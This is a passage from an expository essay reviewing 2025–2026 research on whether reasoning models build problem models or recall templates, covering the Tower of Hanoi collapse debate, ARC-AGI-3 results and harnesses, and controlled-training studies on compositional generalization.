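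Shojaee and colleagues' best evidence comes from comparing puzzles. Claude could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, it typically went wrong by the fourth move. Random slips can't explain this, since a slip rate low enough to allow 100 correct moves would rarely cause an error within 11. They suspect that the web has few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. Alternatively, River Crossing may be harder per move, because the solver has to search for a safe crossing, while the Hanoi procedure always determines the next move. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) likewise treats solution length as only one of three properties that limit what a model can learn, along with the number of available moves and how local their effects are.

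### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

The best-known reply is Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which makes three main objections.

One possible explanation for the collapse is that the models ran out of tokens, or stopped early to avoid doing so. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well below that size, but argues that the models stopped deliberately, citing a replication in which one wrote that it would break off "to avoid making this too long". This may explain some failures on the largest puzzles, but not those at eight disks, where the solution has 255 moves and the models typically made an illegal or wrong move around move 40 or 50. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later tested Hanoi with a limit of 30,000 tokens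 and found that no answer was cut off.

Lawsen's second objection is correct. With a boat that holds three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, and Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to find one. They dropped those cases in a revised version, but point out that most of their models had already failed with three pairs, a case that can be solved.

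Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. The models that did this with very high accuracy included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of those whose accuracy had collapsed, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models could not have produced such a program from a memorized list of moves for small puzzles, but they could have memorized the program itself, since the puzzle is a common exercise in programming courses. The result is therefore evidence against narrow templates, but it doesn't show whether the models built anything new for this problem.

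Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each Hanoi answer short by asking for a few moves at a time, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. It did solve River Crossing puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but these can be solved by repeating a simple pattern. Two pairs cross and one pair rows back until everyone is across after 197 trips, and no actor ever leaves their agent. Larger puzzles aren't necessarily harder, since the model had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where few routes work.

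### Whether slips can explain the collapse

With random sampling, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles in Apple's experiment. If its errors were independent, that would mean it made each move correctly 99.3% of the time, and at that rate it would solve only 3% of nine-disk puzzles. R1's collapse at nine disks is therefore what you would expect from occasional errors alone.

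Shojaee and colleagues reject this explanation because R1 also collapsed, at eight disks, when they set its temperature to zero, which made it always choose the most probable token. This removes the randomness in choosing tokens, but the most probable token can still be wrong. Since repeated runs at temperature zero should be nearly identical, one bad token can turn 18% into 0%.

Other details don't fit a constant rate of slips. If the first error typically comes around move 45, a model with a constant error rate would solve the 31-move, five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but Claude was nearly perfect at it. Claude also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it got past move 100 with ten. For some reason, each move was less reliable in the larger puzzles.

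One candidate is that errors build up instead of striking independently. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suppose that small inaccuracies accumulate as a model processes a long run of similar tokens, and that it writes a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters: a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

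accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r c²))

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Independent slips that gave 98% at length 50 would still give about 93% at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight tasks and found that the formula usually fitted well, while the simpler one for independent slips did not. A good fit doesn't prove the mechanism, because a stored pattern that ran out at a certain size would also give a plateau and then a drop. But a steep collapse clearly doesn't require one.

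*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a long task that requires no planning, a control that Apple's experiment lacked. The model gets a list that assigns numbers to common words, then receives one word at a time and has to keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but without reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. This drop can't reasonably be attributed to a failure to understand addition.

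In the same experiment, accuracy at a given step fell when Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the models' earlier answers, so the models' own errors led to more errors. Reasoning removed this effect, so the effect probably doesn't explain the failures of the reasoning models Apple tested. Reasoning also made much longer runs possible. When given all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

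### One move at a time

If length is the problem, splitting the task into single moves should solve it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method to complete the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. For each move, GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The software repeated each question until one answer was three votes ahead.

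Voting works because mistakes rarely coincide. If the model errs once in 1,000 times and always gives the same wrong answer, that answer gets three votes ahead about once in a billion moves, so a million-move run should succeed 99.9% of the time. In a trial that ran the same 10,000 steps twice, no step went wrong both times. The error rate per move also stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models can handle only the sizes they have memorized.

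The result shows that GPT-4.1-mini could apply a stated rule to an arbitrary position, with mostly random mistakes. It doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini built a model of the puzzle, since the prompt contained the strategy and the software kept track of the disks.

The same method is unreliable on Checker Jumping. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave newer models the best strategy for each puzzle and asked for one move per call. In the Tower of Hanoi, errors were fairly rare at every step. In Checker Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but at a few, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. Voting can't correct those steps because the wrong answer gets the most votes. With voting, GPT-5.2 (at low reasoning effort) succeeded in 96% of runs with 16 checkers a side and in none with 15.

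Random errors, whatever their rate, could not make the smaller puzzle impossible and the larger one easy, so GPT-5.2 was evidently misapplying the strategy in particular positions. Different models had trouble with different steps, so the puzzle itself was not the cause. Pushkin and Abbé then had the models forecast eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, and pooled forecasts made from neighboring positions. GPT-5.2's success rate rose to 100% with 15 checkers and was 80% with 17. It could get the difficult moves right when it also worked out what followed from them.

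These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may have different weaknesses or none. Collapses on puzzles like these also poorly predicted what reasoning models would do next. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes "intellectual whiplash" at seeing reasoning models win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad so soon after Apple's paper.

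### Automata with more conditions

A problem can also grow by adding conditions or nesting them inside one another. Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Memorization* with finite automata, a standard topic in computer science courses. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one letter at a time, moves between a fixed set of states, and accepts the string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. The language model gets a description of some strings and must design an automaton that accepts exactly those.

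The familiar exercises were 90 problems with published solutions. The researchers also designed 180 new problems. They wrote 60 by hand, combining conditions that rarely occur together, and generated the other 120 by building random machines and converting them into formulas, many of which were deeply nested.

| Questions and prompt | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
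| Facts about automata | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Familiar exercises | 84.2% | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| New problems, direct prompt | 20.7% | 59.1% | 29.3% |
| New problems, told to reason step by step | 16.7% | 51.9% | 23.3% |
| New problems, told to try four standard methods | 24.1% | Often timed out | 54.0% |

Shelat and colleagues attribute the drop to memorization, but the new problems were also bigger. In their main example, all three models could build a machine for strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last letter is a. All three failed when the condition applied to the fourth-to-last letter and no a could come after a double b. The researchers say the two tasks need similar reasoning, but the smallest machine for the first has 8 states and the smallest for the second has 17. A fair test would compare the new problems with familiar exercises that have equally large solutions. Adding an instruction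 to the prompt to try several textbook methods also nearly doubled Gemini's score.

Some of the mistakes are better evidence of templates. The formula a*(a+b)(a+b)*a describes strings of at least two letters that end in a. A model read it as "ends in a", a common textbook exercise, and dropped the length condition. The formula is short, so a long calculation can't explain the mistake. In contrast, when the models used a mechanical method that converts any formula into a machine, they generally handled moderate nesting and failed when the intermediate machine became very large.

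The researchers then gave each model up to three hints on each problem it had got wrong. The first hint listed strings that the model's machine wrongly accepted or rejected. The second identified the stage of the work that had gone wrong, and the third identified the exact error. The table shows the share of these problems that the models corrected after the first hint and the share that remained wrong after all three.

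| Difficulty | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60%, 0% | 85%, 0% | 57%, 0% |
| Medium | 10%, 38% | 39%, 20% | 49%, 26% |
| Hard | 31%, 54% | 53%, 39% | 32%, 45% |

A solver with a problem model should be able to use a counterexample to find the faulty part and repair it. The models often did this, even on hard problems. But they didn't repair 39% to 54% of their failures on hard problems after being told exactly what was wrong, which suggests that they couldn't change one part of a large machine and keep the rest consistent. Shelat and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, so we can't tell from their scores whether a model would make the same mistake on a fresh attempt.

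The size at which a model fails is, by itself, weak evidence about what it lacks, so repeated attempts matter. If its errors occur at different steps each time and single steps stay accurate as the puzzle grows, as in the Tower of Hanoi, the model has a usable procedure but carries it out unreliably. A missing or faulty problem model is the better explanation when the model fails within a few moves or repeats the same mistake at the same step, as GPT-5.2 did in Checker Jumping.

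## Games and puzzles whose rules must be discovered

The prompt for Checker Jumping states the rules, so even a model that fails the puzzle has been told which moves are legal. When the rules are hidden, a solver must also work out which parts of the picture are objects, how they behave and what counts as winning. Puzzles with hidden rules are therefore the most direct behavioral test of model-building.

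Retrieval can still help. A model trained on text about thousands of video games can retrieve the ideas that keys open doors and that guards are best avoided. But it can't determine from memory which idea applies to a game nobody has described, and each wrong idea it tries uses up a move.

The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI series, which Chollet began in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, now runs them.

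### Grid puzzles

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees two to six pairs of colored grids. Each pair shows a grid before and after the same hidden rule is applied, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Case and Danger call this "science in miniature" in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

Suppose that in the first pair a blue square moves three cells to the right. The rule "move three cells right" fits this pair but not the second, where the square moves five cells. In both pairs the square stops against a gray wall, so a better rule is "slide right until something is in the way". In the third pair the square slides left, and its red mark is on its left side instead of its right. The mark must set the direction, so the solver changes that part of the rule and keeps the part about the wall. The pairs are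 only a partial checker, because a rule that can't reproduce them is wrong, but one that does may still fail on the new grid.

Every puzzle has its own rule, but the rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, symmetry and objects that move and collide. People take about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which usually combines two or more rules.

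Ordinary language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which exposed it to the format and the basic ideas but not to the rules of the test puzzles.

A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, almost any test puzzle will resemble one from training, and the model will have little left to work out. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says it believes this has happened with leading models, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain numbers and wrote in its reasoning that 3 is green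 and 6 is magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colors for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the color code.

This is convincing evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC-AGI material in training, but much weaker evidence of large-scale practice, because the color code appears wherever people display or discuss the public puzzles.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, uses games instead of pictures. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The designers avoided text, numbers and familiar symbols, so an in-game key doesn't look like a key and green doesn't mean "go". The first level is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

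Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what it means by its frequent statement that humans can solve 100% of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, played a game called tu93 when it could also write and run code. Astra worked as a solver with a problem model should. The game resembles a maze, so Astra first wrote a program to find routes. But tu93 also has guards, and a program that accounted only for walls would send the player straight into them, so Astra added a second program with rules for combat. Some enemies patrol, which means a square can be safe now and deadly two moves later, so a third program modeled their movements. A fourth compared Astra's predictions with what the game showed.

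### Scoring by the number of actions

Someone who tries everything will eventually win many games without understanding them, so ARC-AGI-3 scores how few actions a player needs. The score for a level is

(h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number a typical successful person took on a first attempt (roughly the median). If people take 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so an AI that finishes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions scores 6/15 × 1/4, or 10%. Being faster than people on one level earns a small bonus, but the bonus can't make up for an unfinished level.

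momom2, a LessWrong user, objects that the human baseline is noisy and that the formula is informative mainly for players close to human level. The second point is clearly right. A model that finishes the first level of every five-level game with four times the human number of actions scores 0.4%. So does a model that plays the first level as well as a person in one game out of 16 and gets nowhere in the others. At the top of the scale the score is much easier to interpret. The set on which the foundation tests commercial models has 55 games, and failing only the last level of a single five-level game would lower a perfect score to 99.4%.

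Only moves in the game count as actions, and a model can think for any length of time between them. In its chain of thought, it could compare hundreds of stored templates with what it has seen so far and make a move only when one fits. A high score for using few actions is therefore good evidence against blind trial and error in the game, but not against a long search through templates between moves.

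### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

The foundation keeps most of its games private and reports official scores only on those. The table gives the best official scores under two harnesses. A harness is the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model and carries forward the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

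| Results from | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had also reached 30.2% over the summer.

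GPT-6 Astra, run with the Provider Adapter at its highest reasoning effort, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after AI could finish the games.

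Astra's 99.9% run used a lot of reasoning and cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

### Remembering the last move

The gap between the table's two columns is as large as the difference between two generations of models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains much of this gap. GPT-5.6 Sol had helped solve open problems in mathematics and had finished Pokémon FireRed, so OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that it did badly on simple two-dimensional games.

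The official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. When the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on these games.

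Some of that tripling is due to the squared formula. A model that already finishes every level would triple its score by going from 36% to 62% of human efficiency. But the settings also let GPT-5.6 Sol finish levels it had never reached. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with these settings.

Memory matters so much here because a solver can't repair a rule once it has lost the reasons for it. This should change how we read the failures from earlier in the year. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of two models that scored below 0.5%. The models dropped correct hypotheses or held on to wrong ones, and often showed a pattern the analysis calls "True Local Effect, False World Model". These look like the failures of a solver without a problem model, but a solver that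 builds one and loses most of it after every move would probably fail in similar ways.

Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort support this explanation.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little, probably because without it the model reasons in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference. Astra scored 96.7% even with no private reasoning, so preserving that reasoning can't fully explain the adapter's advantage. Its better handling of long histories probably matters too.

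The foundation still reports both scores because it thinks a future general intelligence should manage with its own notes. Measuring this is reasonable, but it mostly tests note-taking. The Provider Adapter is a fairer test of whether a model can build a problem model at all, because it adds no knowledge of the games or advice on how to play them, and the human testers also kept their memories between moves. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet made a similar distinction in his reply to OpenAI, accepting general settings that every customer can use and rejecting harnesses made for the benchmark.

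### Harnesses that tell the model to build a model

Some harnesses supply much more than memory. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Schema, a harness that makes a language model play "like physicists". The model first chooses which patches of color to treat as objects and which of their properties to track. Then it writes the game's mechanism as a program that predicts the next grid from the current one and an action. It checks the program against every recorded move, corrects it where the predictions are wrong, and uses it to plan its next moves before making them in the game.

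GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, up from 13.33% with the official harness. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.98% with Schema. These figures are slightly inflated because Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the higher score. The games are also public and easier than the private ones. The foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human games, to show how little a public score can mean.

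In Schema, the harness tells the language model to form a hypothesis, write it down and test it, so the people who designed the harness did part of the reasoning. They supplied a very general template, the experimental method, and GPT-5.6 Sol filled it in with a working description of a game whose rules nobody had given it. That description is a problem model on any reasonable definition. Schema therefore shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could build a problem model when told to, but not that it would think of doing so on its own.

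More specific help is harder to defend. Before the launch, the foundation asked researchers to develop harnesses on three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. Two games are weak evidence for that, though the 97.1% score shows that the model could read the grid and play well once it had a suitable strategy.

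Later results suggest that elaborate guidance isn't needed. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, uses a method called PRO-LONG, which keeps the whole history in a searchable log and lets the model look up what it needs. PRO-LONG scored about as well as Schema with a sixth to a quarter of the tokens, though the Strands agent still wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. NVIDIA (2026) reports 100% for Claude Opus 5 with another general-purpose agent system. ARC Prize (2026), in its midyear description of the contest's leaders, reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, found its model played worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised in Python. The third-placed entry had its best run with all its extra machinery turned off.

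So the objection has some force against Schema and a good deal against the Duke harness. It has little force against Astra's 99.9%, because the Provider Adapter contains no instructions for the model to write or test anything.

### What Astra wrote in its notes

ARC Prize examined how Astra played as well as how it scored. It reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", writing the mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it invented as it played.

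The examples come mostly from the game s5i5, in which colored mechanisms extend, retract and rotate. One of Astra's notes reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 are colors, so this is a plan to change the lengths of two mechanisms in a set order. Another note lists the coordinates to click for each operation. In a different game, wa30, a note gives the turn, the player's position and facing direction, and whether the player is carrying anything.

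These notes are better evidence than an ordinary chain of thought, which a model may write without using. The Standard harness discards the private reasoning after every move, so Astra could reuse a conclusion from it only by writing that conclusion in the notes. The notes also separate what stays fixed in a game (which control does what) from what changes (current lengths and positions), which a stored solution to a similar game would not need to do.

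This evidence is limited because ARC Prize chose the examples and doesn't report how often the notes were correct. It also didn't alter a note to see whether Astra's next moves would change to match, which would be the most direct test of whether the model relied on it. The strongest single piece of evidence is the program from tu93 that checked predictions against observations, but Astra wrote that program in the PRO-LONG harness, where it could run code.

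The level-by-level results also fit ARC Prize's interpretation. A solver that tried one template after another would probably waste moves throughout a game as each template failed, but Astra usually needed fewer actions than people, including on late levels that combine several mechanics. The hidden search described earlier could produce the same record, but only if the templates were general enough to combine into a description of each new game. Such a search would differ little from building a problem model.

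### The 2026 contest and some very small systems

The foundation also runs an annual contest in which systems work on hidden puzzles offline with limited computing power, so they cannot look anything up and leaks are unlikely. On 4 December 2026 it announced that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, had scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. Four teams passed 85%, and Chen's system won what EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

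Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, without explaining how Chen combined them. Test-time adaptation means adjusting a system to the puzzle it is solving. The 2025 winner, a team from NVIDIA, used a method of this kind. It trained a network with 4 billion parameters on a large set of artificial puzzles, then trained it further during the test. Chollet and colleagues put the cost at $0.20 per puzzle. Because the parameters of such a system change during the test, unlike those of a commercial language model, the network can store part of what it learns about a new puzzle.

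ARC Prize (2025) called the main theme of that year "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves a candidate solution. ARC-AGI suits this approach unusually well because a system can immediately check whether a candidate rule fits the example pairs, while many real problems offer no such check.

The contest excludes stored answers, but it does not establish how much a high score reflects general ability. Some very small systems help clarify this.

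| System | What it is | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2020 contest | A search through combinations of hand-written operations | About 20% on ARC-AGI-1 |
| Vakde's model | A small transformer that cost 67 cents to train | 44% on ARC-AGI-1, 7% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| AlexNot | A program search with no neural network | 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Unnamed entry in 2026 | A network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch | 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 |

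Case and Danger built AlexNot, which searches for the shortest program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It starts from hand-written detectors for features such as shapes and symmetries, combines and mutates candidate programs, and keeps the ones that describe the examples most compactly. It needs 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. When Case and Danger combined it with the 2025 winner's system, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

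In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network for an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The training data consisted of the public training puzzles and the test puzzles with their answers hidden, and included no English text. Vakde points out that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles.

None of these systems was trained on web text, so none could have retrieved a solution from it. AlexNot does build a problem model in a narrow sense, because it assembles new programs for each puzzle and discards those that don't fit. But it builds them from parts that people chose for this kind of puzzle, and it would be useless for a question about a contract or a proof. An ARC-AGI score is therefore good evidence that a system found rules it hadn't been given, but by itself it is poor evidence that the system could do the same where nobody has prepared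 the parts.

The comparison doesn't fully apply to Astra, a general OpenAI model that can also write software and prove theorems. The current ARC-AGI-3 games also have no comparable shortcut. In a 2025 preview contest, a small network that learned which actions would change the screen won with a score of 12.58%, mostly by exploring as much as it could. That approach is nearly useless now that scoring depends on the number of actions.

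### Practice on similar games

The remaining objection is that developers knew what kind of games to expect. The foundation published three games in July 2025 and 25 in March 2026, six months before Astra's results. A developer could have generated thousands of similar games and trained a model on them, as the foundation suspects happened with the grid puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this risk and notes that such training would raise scores without improving a model at anything else.

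The foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. These precautions make it unlikely that a model could learn the public games and reuse the solutions, but they can't establish how similar the private games are to anything a developer may have generated in secret.

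If a developer did train on thousands of lookalikes, the model might have learned a set of mechanics, such as patrols or extending arms, or it might have learned how to investigate an unknown game. A model that knows only a set of mechanics should do badly on a game with an unfamiliar one, while a model that can investigate should need only a few more moves. The near-perfect scores suggest either that the model learned to investigate or that it had already learned every mechanic in 55 games designed to be different. Results by mechanic, with the unusual ones listed separately, would help to decide between these explanations.

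A better control would be a game from outside the family that was released after the model's training. OpenAI mentions a possible example, in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game newer than the model's training data. This is a weak test of discovering rules, however, because the game's cards come with written explanations and its predecessor has many published guides.

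Even if Astra had no special practice, the games show only that it can build models from familiar parts. The designers limited the games to objects, simple geometry, basic physics and things that pursue goals, because they wanted untrained people to succeed. The rules never change at random, and every level has a definite end. A research problem may require a concept that nobody has yet, and researchers may not learn after each step whether their last guess was wrong. The foundation is designing ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, around tasks that require new ideas.

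## Training models on data the experimenter controls

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-6 Astra practiced on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The same doubt applies to any test of a commercial model. An experimenter who writes the training data knows exactly what the model has seen, and can therefore be sure that a test problem is new to it.

In the usual design, the experimenter invents simple operations f and g and teaches the model each one. The experimenter leaves some combinations, such as f(g(x)), out of the training data and then tests the model on them. The model should succeed if it can combine known operations, but not if it has stored only whole problems. Other versions hold out longer inputs, deeper nestings or unfamiliar formats.

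Full control over the training data requires training from scratch, which limits the model's size. Many teams instead take a pretrained model and teach it something artificial, such as functions with meaningless names. They can be sure that the pretraining data did not contain "func_16", but they do not know how much code with nested functions it contained.

### Four problems made from two operations

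*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* describes fully controlled experiments on strings of letters. Each problem has two steps, and each step either shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet or moves the first letter to the end, which gives four kinds of problem. Models scored 100% on the kinds they had trained on, but models trained on three of the kinds scored 0.01% on the fourth.

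When the problem missing from training had two position steps, the models always wrote the first step correctly but almost never reached the right answer. According to the paper, they continued with the most similar combination from training. The training data made this mistake easy because, in the three problems the models had seen, an alphabet step always followed an initial position step. A model could therefore fit the data perfectly without using the second instruction in those cases.

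Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and sometimes added or dropped letters to reach four.

The paper supports its conclusion with a theorem, which in simplified form is

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a sampling term

Here B is the largest possible error and Δ measures how much the training and test data differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem can't explain the failures. A held-out combination has no overlap with the training data, so Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B. That is twice the largest possible error, so every model satisfies the bound, however accurate it is.

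*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) reports a very different result. Transformers trained on 30 to 100 combinations of five functions, written out step by step, handled 3,125 unseen combinations almost perfectly. The variety of training combinations is the most likely reason, because a shortcut based on which function follows which is much less likely to fit dozens of combinations than three. A model trained only on the separate functions couldn't combine them.

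The 0.01% result is evidence that a transformer can fail to learn how to combine steps, but not that it is unable to learn this. Even in the letter experiments, the models improved quickly once about 1.5 in every 10,000 fine-tuning examples were the kind that had been missing. They had probably already learned most of what they needed, like GPT-4 with base-9 addition.

### Memorization and skill growing together

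In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, and her statement that he is a knave would be true, which is a contradiction. So Bob is a knave, and Ann is a knight because she told the truth about him.

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated puzzles with two to eight people and fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 of each size. They then edited one statement, or part of one, in each training puzzle so that the solution changed. Their memorization score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original version but not after the edit. If a model solves 90 of 100 original puzzles and still solves 40 of those 90 after the edit, its score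 is 0.5.

For eight-person puzzles, the score on training puzzles reached about 0.5, which indicates a lot of memorization. But training on puzzles of one size also generally raised accuracy on new puzzles of other sizes, including larger ones. This happened even when the training data contained only answers and no reasoning.

As training continued, Llama's memorization score rose even though the model failed a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved once they were edited. Both can happen because the score is that share multiplied by the model's accuracy. If accuracy rises from 40% to 100% while the share falls from 80% to 50%, the score rises from 0.32 to 0.5.

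A model can solve a familiar puzzle from memory or by a method, and editing the puzzle makes only the memory useless. A drop in accuracy on an edited benchmark therefore shows that memory was helping, but the model may still have a method. The method these models learned was fairly narrow. When Xie and colleagues made the knights lie and the knaves tell the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero.

### Harder problems, combined skills and new methods

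In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a mathematics problem can go beyond what a model was trained on. They wrote 40 problem generators, which let them choose exactly what a model is trained and tested on.

| What is new | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Count the rectangles in a regular 8-sided figure | The same for a 12-sided figure |
| Combination | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
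| Method | Count the five-letter words that a few given letters can make, case by case | Count the n-letter words from three letters, each available n − 1 times |

In the last example, working through cases becomes impractical as n grows. It is much easier to count all 3ⁿ length-n strings made from three letters and subtract the three that repeat a single letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems for each setting. After training on the two easiest levels of a logic puzzle, the model's accuracy rose by 61 points at those levels and by 53 points at harder ones. The corresponding gains in geometry were 31 and 8 points.

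Combining skills was much harder to learn than the individual skills. The model improved greatly on many individual skills, by nearly 70 points on one type of geometry problem, but gained little or nothing on most combined problems. Weak individual skills explain some of this gap. After training, the model solved only 22% of pattern-matching problems, so it would fail most problems that need pattern matching even if it combined skills perfectly.

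On problems that needed a new method, accuracy mostly stayed close to zero. The model started at 70% on one set of these problems, about the rank of a matrix. Training lowered that accuracy by 30 points while raising accuracy on ordinary rank problems by 56 points. Training seems to have strengthened the usual method so much that the model used it where it didn't work.

Sun and colleagues started with Qwen, a pretrained model, so they controlled its later training data but not its pretraining data. One obvious possible cause of their negative result on combinations is that the training never rewarded the model for combining anything.

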